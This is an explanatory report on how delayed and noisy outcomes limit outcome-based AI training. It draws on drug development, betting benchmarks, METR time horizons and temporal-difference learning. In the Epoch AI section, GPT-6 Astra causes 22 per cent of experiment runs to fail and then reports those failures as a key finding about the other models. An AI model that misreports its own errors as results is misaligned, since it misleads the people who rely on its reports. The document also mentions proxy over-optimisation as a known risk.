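# Learning from outcomes that take years: verification delay and credit assignment in professional work

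## What verification delay is and why credit is hard to assign

Verification delay is the calendar time between a decision and the moment someone can check its result. Credit assignment means working out how much each of many earlier decisions contributed to a later result. Both matter for artificial intelligence because developers now train many models by rewarding them for results. Developers can check a mathematical answer or a computer program within seconds. In drug development, investment, education and institutional reform, the result may take years, and by then many other decisions have also shaped it.

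### A drug target from 2019

A drug target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug will act on. A team that picks one today may learn only a decade later whether patients live longer. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine is partway through this wait. In 2019 it used its AI software to search for targets in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs with a median survival of about two to four years after diagnosis. The software ranked the protein TNIK first of five, according to Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* reports that the company had a candidate molecule by February 2021, began enrolling patients for a phase II trial in April 2023 and saw the last patient in August 2024.

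That trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, while the placebo group lost an average of 20.3. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced plans for a larger trial of the drug, now named rentosertib, which will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), so even that patient's year of treatment ends eight years after the choice of TNIK.

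*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the trial's primary measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, not survival. Lung capacity is a proxy here, an early measure that people use in place of the final outcome. The final outcome is the result they ultimately care about, such as survival, realised return or adult earnings. Doctors call a proxy for a clinical outcome in a trial a surrogate endpoint.

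If the large trial fails, TNIK may have been the wrong target, or it may have been the right target but the molecule was poor. The dose may have been too low, or a year may have been too short to see the benefit. A success would be nearly as hard to interpret, because the company still would not know whether another protein on the list would have led to a better drug.

### How outcome-based training works

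Outcome-based training is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the final result of its work rather than for resembling human examples. The model attempts a task, and a checker, usually another program, scores the result. This score, called the reward, is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely, and the model tries again. One complete attempt, from the first action to the final result, is called an episode.

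*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its R1 model in this way. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt at a problem by subtracting the mean reward for all the attempts from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the model gets a mathematics problem right in two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm applies the same score to every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls the uniform score a crude approximation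 that nonetheless works when attempts are short.

Mathematics and code suit this loop because checks are quick and attempts are easy to repeat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where a program can do the checking: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. Repetition also needs a fixed starting point. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that operates software through its screen. Each training task has a fixed initial state and a checking program that must return 0 in that state and 1 in a reference state where the task is complete. The agent can therefore attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point, whereas Insilico cannot return to its 2019 starting point to try a different protein.

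Quick checks can be incomplete. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that unit tests, the small programs developers use to check code, cover only a fraction of the possible inputs. A program can pass them all and still be wrong, so even in code the reward is often a proxy for correctness. But the reward arrives in seconds, and a developer who finds a gap in the tests can close it the same day.

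### Five difficulties

People who say a field has "slow feedback" may mean any of five things. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, and they call for different remedies.

Calendar delay is the simplest of them. A paint maker might want to know which of two paints survives ten winters. It coats identical boards, stands them side by side in a field and waits. The delay is as long as a drug programme's, but credit is easy to assign because the boards differ only in their paint. Delay alone doesn't make results scarce either. If the firm puts out a thousand boards every year, it will get a thousand results every year once the first decade is over. But it has no results during that decade, and the results it gets afterwards are for paints it mixed ten years earlier.

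The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of an episode and its result. A long horizon can make credit hard to assign even when the result comes quickly. Zhang cites a set-up in which coding agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens to finish a task, with a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end. Such a run can finish within a day. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, or an average of at most 1/64 of a bit per turn. If the run fails, a wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, makes the general point that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as the horizon grows.

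A value function estimates the final reward expected from the present state of a task, and is an established tool for handling long horizons. Drug development is a rough example. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter phase I trials never reach approval, according to *Precision cardiovascular medicine*. If approval is worth 1 and failure 0, a typical drug entering phase I has a value of about 0.1. A decision that raises the estimate to 0.2 can then be credited immediately, years before approval, provided the estimate is sound.

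Noise means that the same decision, in what looks like the same situation, can lead to different results. A poker player may call a bet with an 80 per cent chance of winning and lose the hand a minute later. Even with only one decision to judge and hardly any delay, a good call like this loses one time in five. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that when feedback is noisy and late, lucky outcomes are hard to tell from those that informed decisions caused. Poker players get round the noise by playing thousands of hands.

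Most professionals never see thousands of outcomes. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, which covers 2017 to 2023, includes only nine companies. (Biologics are drugs made from living cells or organisms.) The number of outcomes can also overstate the evidence, because outcomes count as separate evidence only if they are independent, meaning that they do not share the same causes. A fund that backs twenty start-ups in one year does not get twenty independent outcomes, since a rise in interest rates affects them all. If the results of any two start-ups have a correlation of 0.3, the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.3), makes the twenty worth about three independent results for estimating an average.

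The last difficulty is that nobody sees the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a sore throat and the patient is well within the week. Most sore throats clear up in that time anyway, so the recovery is weak evidence that the antibiotic helped. This is true even when the recovery is quick and the doctor treats many patients this way.

Zhang gives a small proof, restated here as a medical example, that it can be impossible to tell from any quantity of records even whether a treatment helps or harms. In the example, half of all patients have a trait that the records omit. A doctor can sense it and gives a drug to exactly those patients, and everybody recovers, with the drug or without. In one possible world, the patients with the trait would have died without the drug, and the others would have recovered either way. In another, the patients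 with the trait would have recovered anyway, and the drug would have killed the others. Giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would save half of all patients in the first world and kill half of them in the second, but the records are identical in both.

In software, an experimenter can sometimes restore the exact state before an action, try a different action and keep everything else the same. The average difference in reward is then, as Zhang shows, an unbiased estimate of what the action contributed. This is not possible in medicine, where the closest equivalent is a randomised trial. The large rentosertib trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, which provides a counterfactual for taking the drug, and with 320 patients much of the noise between individuals will average out. Randomisation and sample size help little in judging the choice of TNIK as the target, because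 that was one decision with one eventual result, and nobody can observe what Insilico would have achieved by spending the same years on another protein.

### Typical lags and proxies

The length of the wait depends on the starting point. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) studied 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014, and found a median of 36 years from the start of research on a target to approval. Most of those years passed before any clinical trial began. *Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug development, gives 10 to 15 years for a pipeline that begins with target identification, which is closer to what a team faces when it makes its choice. Clinical trials and regulatory review alone take about 10.5 years, according to figures for 2011 to 2020 quoted in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*: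 2.3 for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review.

The investment figure in the table comes from the nine biotechnology start-ups and measures the time until the drug is approved. An investor who sells before then learns the return sooner. In education, the delay depends on the child's age. Institutional reform has no standard figure because the results of a new procurement rule and a new constitution take very different lengths of time to appear.

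| Field | Decision | Final outcome | Typical lag | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | Which target to pursue | Survival | 10 to 15 years from target identification to approval, according to *Trained Immunity* | Laboratory or physiological measure, such as lung capacity |
| Investment | Which start-up to fund | Realised return | Median of 13.5 years from first financing to FDA approval, according to *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* | Valuation at the next funding round |
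| Education | Which teacher or curriculum a child gets | Adult earnings | About 20 years, from a classroom at age 6 to a wage at 26 | Test scores at the end of the year |
| Institutional reform | Which rule or agency to change | Lasting change in how the institution performs | No standard figure | Laws passed, or scores on governance indices |

### The positions in dispute

Everyone agrees that these waits are long, but there are five main positions on how much they limit what a model can learn.

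1. Delay is a hard limit. Models will improve fastest where checks are quick and will lag where they are slow, which follows if fast checking belongs among the conditions for trainability, as it does for the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

2. Better credit assignment overcomes the delay. If algorithms can trace a late result back to the decisions that caused it, each result teaches far more, and Zhang counts 56 methods for doing this with language models from January 2024 to July 2026 alone.

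3. Validated proxies can replace the wait. Statisticians can combine several early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the final outcome that they fit on past data and use to estimate a treatment's long-run effect. The danger is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so hard that it rises while the final outcome stalls or falls.

4. Past cases and short-dated forecasts can supply the results now. A model with a training cutoff, a date after which it has seen no data, can practise on decisions whose later results people already know, as long as there is no leakage, meaning information about the result that slips into the inputs. Ren and colleagues tested their target-finding software in this way, with data from before a set date, though what it had to predict was which targets the industry would take up next, not which would yield working drugs.

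5. Expert grading can stand in for the result. Specialists judge the quality of a decision when someone makes it, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the model learns from their marks. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) belongs to the recent research on grading of this kind.

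## The case that delay limits what can be trained, and the reply that skill transfers

People who think delay is a hard limit point out that today's outcome-based training needs a checker, and that a slow checker makes training slow. Jason Wei turned this into a rule he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

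### Five conditions for easy training

Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable. Two of his examples are near opposite ends of the scale. One is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1, a geometry problem of the kind that Google's AlphaEvolve system solves by repeatedly proposing and checking answers. The other is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits to the general population. The table applies the five properties to both examples, but Wei himself scores only the hexagon problem, which has all five.

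| Condition | Packing hexagons | Bison and broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, smaller is better | Mostly, if the measure is length of life |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with new volunteers for each diet |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes | Only in a large trial, because people differ so much |
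| Answers differ by degree, not just right or wrong | Yes | Yes, in years of life gained |

The diet example fails outright only on speed, but slowness tends to weaken the other conditions too. Long trials are expensive, so sponsors run few of them and enrol fewer people in each, which makes the results noisier. Wei puts most weight on the pace of iteration. A neural network learns most when it can take many small steps with plenty of signal in each, and he thinks this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical world.

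The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei observes that AI has so far solved most of its benchmarks, that nearly all the popular ones of the past decade had agreed answers and quick, cheap, reliable checks, and that a benchmark without these would have struggled to become popular. This record shows that AI progresses quickly on tasks that are easy to verify, but it includes too few slow-to-verify tasks to show that progress on those is slower. The main reply to this position relies on the possibility that a model might become good at a slow-to-verify task without training on it.

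### At most one bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much less a model can learn when feedback comes late. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and it can learn up to 16 bits of information from each token at the start and about 3 bits by the end. In outcome-based training with a pass-or-fail result, it can learn at most one bit from a whole attempt.

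The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and the version updated in May 2025 used about 23,000. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. Agents that write software produce far more text. Ord guesses that they output a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would lower the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token.

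A verdict of success or failure provides at most one bit of information. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average information in a verdict is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which reaches 1 only when p is one half. About 10 per cent of drugs that enter phase I are approved, so learning the fate of one provides about 0.47 bits on average. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average is 0.08 bits, because failure is already expected.

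Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who considers how this would work for month-long projects and calls one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make progress". The remark conflates calendar time with the computing needed for each bit, and Ord's argument concerns only the computing. A developer who could run a thousand such projects at once would collect up to a thousand bits a month. Drug development is limited by the number of cases rather than by computing. A thousand drugs entering phase I would yield at most about 470 bits, however long the results took, and more computing could not increase that.

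Ord notes that the figures are ceilings, and that a model may fall well short of them in either stage. Developers can also give marks for partial success. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few. Ord adds that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt worked is nearly always worth knowing, while many of the bits in pre-training cover details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. This difference in value matters a good deal in slow fields, where a single bit, such as whether a class of drugs extends life, can redirect years of research.

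### Three rounds in thirty years

Delay also limits the number of successive rounds of learning, no matter how many cases each round holds. A checker that takes ten minutes allows 144 rounds in a day, while results that take ten years allow three rounds in thirty years. Suppose a developer starts a million cases in 2030. The results arrive in 2040, the developer trains the model on them, and the improved model makes the next set of decisions. Those results arrive in 2050, and a third set arrives in 2060. Starting new cases every year brings in results every year from 2040 but doesn't add a round, because the results that arrive in 2041 come from decisions the untrained model made in 2031.

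How much this matters depends on how far each lesson builds on the last. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits each can serve as an example. Suppose someone can try any number of combinations at once on identical copies of the lock, but must wait ten years to learn how many dials were right in each attempt, counting from the left until the first mistake. Someone with fifty years can solve one dial per round and needs at most 50 attempts. Someone with thirty years can solve two dials, then two more, then the last, which takes up to 210 attempts. Someone with only ten years must try up to 100,000 combinations at once. Parallel cases can therefore replace missing rounds, but the number needed rises slowly at first and then steeply. With twenty dials, three rounds take up to 21 million attempts, compared with 200 over two centuries.

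By the time a result arrives, it reflects an old policy, the rule the model used to choose its actions. If an AI model's decisions from 2016 produced results only this year, that model would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer could still train a current model on those results, but they would come from choices the current model might never make.

Conditions will also have changed by the time the outcome is known. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from European football. At the end of the 2019–20 season, pandemic rules kept crowds out of stadiums and home advantage shrank, so forecasts that relied on earlier seasons were biased. That change took one summer, and a ten-year-old result may reflect interest rates, laws or standard treatments that no longer apply.

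### What learning theory adds

Theorists have studied delayed outcomes in two ways, measuring the delay either in decisions or in time. Neither approach proves that delay sets a hard limit on what can be trained.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many episodes a learner needs if it receives only one total reward at the end of each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm needs about C × d × H³ / ε² episodes. H is the horizon, or the number of decisions in an episode, and ε is how far short of the best possible policy the developer will accept. C measures how widely the situations reached by different policies are spread out, and d is the complexity of the functions the learner has to fit. A task with ten times as many decisions may therefore need a thousand times as many episodes. That is a large increase, but learning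 can still be feasible if the learner's functions are rich enough to represent the true rewards.

Chen and colleagues also prove a much harsher result in the same paper. They construct a task with only two decisions in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d, the number of features the reward depends on. With a reward after each decision, it would need only about d²/ε² episodes. A combination lock gives a rough picture of how this can happen. If each attempt reveals only whether the lock has opened, five ten-digit dials can take up to 100,000 attempts, and repeating a failed combination doesn't help. Methods that spread a late reward over earlier steps are meant to supply the missing feedback on each step. Neither episode count depends on how long a result takes to arrive, so a task can be infeasible to learn even with instant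 results, and manageable even when results take years.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies calendar delay. Much of the paper concerns bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among the same few options and sees only the result of the option it picked. The paper measures the learner's regret, which is how much less total reward it gets than it would have by always choosing the best option.

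When results are random with the same odds every time, delay only adds to the regret, by an amount that depends on how many results are outstanding at once and how much worse the poorer options are. The learner makes some poor choices while it waits and then catches up.

Delay does more harm when results can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent has designed to mislead the learner. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running many copies of the learner side by side, and no copy acts again until its own last result has arrived. A delay of 99 turns requires 100 copies, each learning from a hundredth of the data. If regret would normally grow with the square root of the number of choices made, as it often does, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes ten times as high. They did not prove that bandit learners must suffer this much regret, and later researchers found a better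 bound. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), delay only adds to regret here as well, rather than multiplying it, but the added term keeps growing with the number of choices made.

An added loss is mild for a web advertiser who waits a few minutes to learn whether someone clicked. It is more serious for a fund that makes 1,000 similar decisions a year and waits ten years for each result, because the fund makes its first 10,000 decisions before seeing any results. Those are a third of all its decisions after thirty years, and one in a hundred after a thousand years. Making more decisions each year doesn't reduce that share, because the number made without results rises in proportion. The loss fades only if the work goes on for many times the length of the delay and the odds stay the same throughout, and few investors would count on either.

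### The reply that skill carries over

People who make the main reply accept most of this but argue that models don't need training on slow outcomes, because what they learn from quick tasks (weighing evidence, planning, catching their own mistakes) carries over to slow ones. People rely on something similar when they become heads of research without first having run hundreds of ten-year drug programmes.

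There is some sign that developers already depend on transfer. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, generating millions of tokens per request. OpenAI said it trained the tool on tasks that require a web browser and Python, using the same methods as for its first reasoning model. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the model more reliable at the separate steps. He thinks it can handle long tasks because of good prompts and more running time, not because training traced a final reward back through the whole job.

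Lambert is slightly pessimistic about training models directly on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, because reinforcement learning has always needed many attempts at similar problems, and harder problems allow fewer attempts. He also expects more over-optimisation when rewards are rarer. But if his account of Deep Research is right, training on short tasks produced a useful tool for long ones, which also supports the view that skill transfers.

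Ord suspects that such transfer will be patchy. Google DeepMind once trained agents on Atari video games and found that learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Its Go-playing system far surpassed human players but could not play noughts and crosses. Language models start with much broader skills because of pre-training. Ord hypothesizes that outcome-based training then deepens the skills that developers choose to train and does little for the rest. Evaluators have started to collect evidence that could test this.

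### Longer tasks: METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a half. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the horizon doubles every four months. If that pace has held since o3, the best models now have a horizon of about 40 hours, and at the same pace it would reach a month of full-time work in about eight months.

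This is evidence for transfer from short work to longer work, though the exact numbers are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The step from a week to several months could be harder or easier than a straight line on the chart implies.

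More importantly, most of the tasks on the chart are software tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

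In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models' judgment is improving. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

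METR comes closest to a verdict on long projects in its reviews of individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up from another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

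Data from OpenAI and Google suggest a wide gap between AI performance on test tasks and in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' data on their own staff's use of AI with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. Some of the gap may reflect different ways of measuring a task, but a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every four months.

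This also doesn't transfer neatly to slow fields because a time horizon measures the length of the work, not the wait for its outcome. METR can test a program within minutes of its completion, even if it took 40 hours to write. A pharmacologist may also spend 40 hours choosing a drug target, but then wait more than a decade for the result. A model with a six-month horizon could do six months of connected work on problems like those in METR's tests, but the quality of its choice of drug target would be as uncertain as before.

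### Real work at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the rubric's items. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

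The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. An error like this does little harm if a colleague catches it the same afternoon, but in a project that lasts months, with nobody checking each stage, it could misdirect all the later work.

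Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Research was harder for the models, which could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newly tested models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

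This partly supports the reply that skill transfers. Models trained heavily on machine-checkable work can meet about two-thirds of the requirements for work that people have to judge, though perhaps the easier ones. But Epoch AI's staff could grade everything as soon as it was finished, and a research plan that scores well on a rubric may still produce nothing useful.

### A football season of bets

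General Reasoning, an AI company, built KellyBench to test decisions over a longer run. Grady and colleagues gave each model a simulated bankroll to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, at real bookmakers' odds. The model could study three decades of past results, write its own forecasting programs and bet on the day's matches. After each matchday it received the scores and new statistics. A season took between 500 and 1,000 tool calls, which are separate actions such as running a program or placing a bet.

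The reward for each matchday is the logarithm of the ratio of the bankroll after it to the bankroll before. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole season's growth, so a fall from £100 to £80 and a recovery to £100 cancel out. The best way to maximise this sum is the Kelly criterion, which gives the benchmark its name. If a £1 bet wins £r with probability p, the bettor should stake a fraction (rp − (1 − p)) / r of the bankroll. At r = 1.2 and p = 0.5, that is 8.3 per cent. If the true probability is five percentage points lower, at 0.45, the bet loses money on average and the right stake is nothing.

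All five models in the main comparison lost money on average. Each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Share of expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

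A loss by itself proves little, because bookmakers build a margin of about 5.3 per cent into these odds and few people beat them. All 25 runs also used the same matches, so their outcomes are far from independent. The last column is better evidence because it scores the quality of each strategy on a 52-point rubric, which people with experience at quantitative betting funds helped to write. No model averaged even a third of the points. When the researchers showed the rubric to Claude Opus 4.6 in three extra runs, its returns improved, so at least part of the shortfall came from choosing an approach rather than carrying it out. Giving the model more than 30 research papers did not help.

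Some models failed to generalise within a single season. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained no Premier League matches for the club. In one run, GLM-5 identified on the first matchday that its apparent advantage in betting on Luton was false, and it avoided the club for the rest of the season. But it kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, which were also newly promoted and posed much the same problem. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating Kelly stakes but never managed to use it, and it ended one run by accidentally staking 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match.

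The runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11.1 per cent on average, while those that never adapted lost 70.0 per cent. Stronger models adapted more, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. The models received a clear numerical result after every matchday, but many made poor use of it. Prompt feedback did not make a long series of uncertain decisions easy, and skill at writing code did not carry over to making them.

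The models date from early 2026 and are several releases behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their losses do not measure what AI can do now. Leakage could also have distorted the scores, because the season ended before the developers trained these models. GPT-5.4 recalled one real result in its reasoning but then followed its forecasting program instead. However, leakage would normally raise returns, so it probably does not explain the losses.

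### Skills built in and skills learned on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts the transfer reply because of how AI companies spend their money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points to the many firms that build environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they may one day use. Patel argues that such training would be pointless if models could pick up these skills at work, so the companies must expect models to keep generalising poorly.

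That evidence is indirect and a year old. A company might pay for practice even if its models learned well on the job, because it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but he argues that most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company or project. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job involves hundreds of such details, so it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training process for every one.

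Months of professional work involve many details like these, so Patel's point matters more for long projects than for short tests. Better learning on the job would answer it, and Patel expects models to learn on the job as well as people do in another five to ten years. But while a biologist can tell a learner within seconds whether the dot is a macrophage, no one at Insilico could have told a learner in 2019 whether TNIK was the right target. Even a model that learned from experience as well as any person would have had to wait as long as people did to find out.

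## The case that better credit assignment makes long delays workable

A learner that must wait ten years for a result may still be able to learn from each step towards it. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this position most boldly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. The position relies mainly on temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, as Patel notes in the interview *Richard Sutton*.

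### Agents that learn for years

Most language models learn from short episodes in which a user asks a question, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next exchange. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience that lasts months or years, as people do. A health agent could follow someone's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device and adjust its advice as trends emerge. A science agent could spend years looking for a new material, running simulations and proposing experiments. A step might bring no immediate benefit, or even a loss, and still contribute to the goal.

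The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, resting heart rate, profit or carbon dioxide levels. Developers often rely instead on people who judge advice before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this caps the agent's performance, because it can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue.

An agent that learns from measurements of the world still has to wait for slow results. To learn in the meantime, it needs a value function, an estimate of the final reward to expect from its present state. Silver and Sutton think that training on human ratings let developers do without value functions, and they call for new ways to estimate value functions from long, unfinished streams of experience.

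Both men now have companies that pursue the programme. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, is building a system that learns entirely from its own experience, with no pre-training, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by its investors Huang and Lin. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned.

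### Temporal-difference learning

A hypothetical ten-year project has four stages of two and a half years each. The chance of passing is 40 per cent at the first stage, 50 per cent at the second, 60 per cent at the third and 50 per cent at the last. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a project entering the last stage has a value of 0.5. A project entering the third stage has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the last, so its value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the second stage and 0.06 for the first.

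Temporal-difference learning updates estimates like these each time a project moves from one state to the next. The size of the update depends on the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state the project has left, V(s′) is the value of the state it has entered, and r is any reward it earned on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one.

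Suppose there is no reward before the end and no discounting, so γ is 1. A project that gets through the first stage has an error of 0.15 − 0.06 = +0.09, and one that fails there has an error of 0 − 0.06 = −0.06. The learner changes V(s) by a fraction of the error, say a tenth. Out of ten projects, four will typically raise the estimate by 0.009 each and six will lower it by 0.006 each. These changes cancel, so a correct estimate stays roughly where it is, while a wrong one drifts towards the correct value.

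The learner can use the same error to help judge decisions. If one manager's projects average a positive error in the first stage, that manager is probably making better decisions in that stage than most. The learner can credit those decisions seven and a half years before the projects end.

### A quarter of the wait

The learner can also find these values without following one group of projects for ten years. An organisation that has been starting projects for a long time has some in each of the four stages. Over the next two and a half years, the learner can measure how often projects get through each stage, using a different cohort for each. Multiplying the four rates gives the value of a new project, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, in a quarter of the time.

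The estimate can be more precise as well as faster. With 100 projects in each stage, its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. Following 100 new projects for ten years would give a standard error of about 2.4 points, because only about six would succeed. Part of the gain comes from using more projects, but part from learning about the late stages from every project that reaches them.

This weakens the argument that ten-year results allow only three rounds of learning in thirty years. A learner that can judge its decisions at the end of each stage could have twelve rounds in that time.

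The shortcut works only if the recorded state includes everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose a new way of choosing projects raises the share that pass the first stage from 40 to 60 per cent. If the record shows only that a project passed, the learner will multiply 0.6 by the old second-stage value of 0.15 and conclude that the new method has raised the value of a project from 0.06 to 0.09. But if the extra projects only looked good in early tests and will all fail later, the second-stage value for this cohort is 0.10, and the value of a new project is still 0.06. If they fail in the final stage, the learner won't find out for ten years. Surrogate endpoints in medicine depend on a similar assumption.

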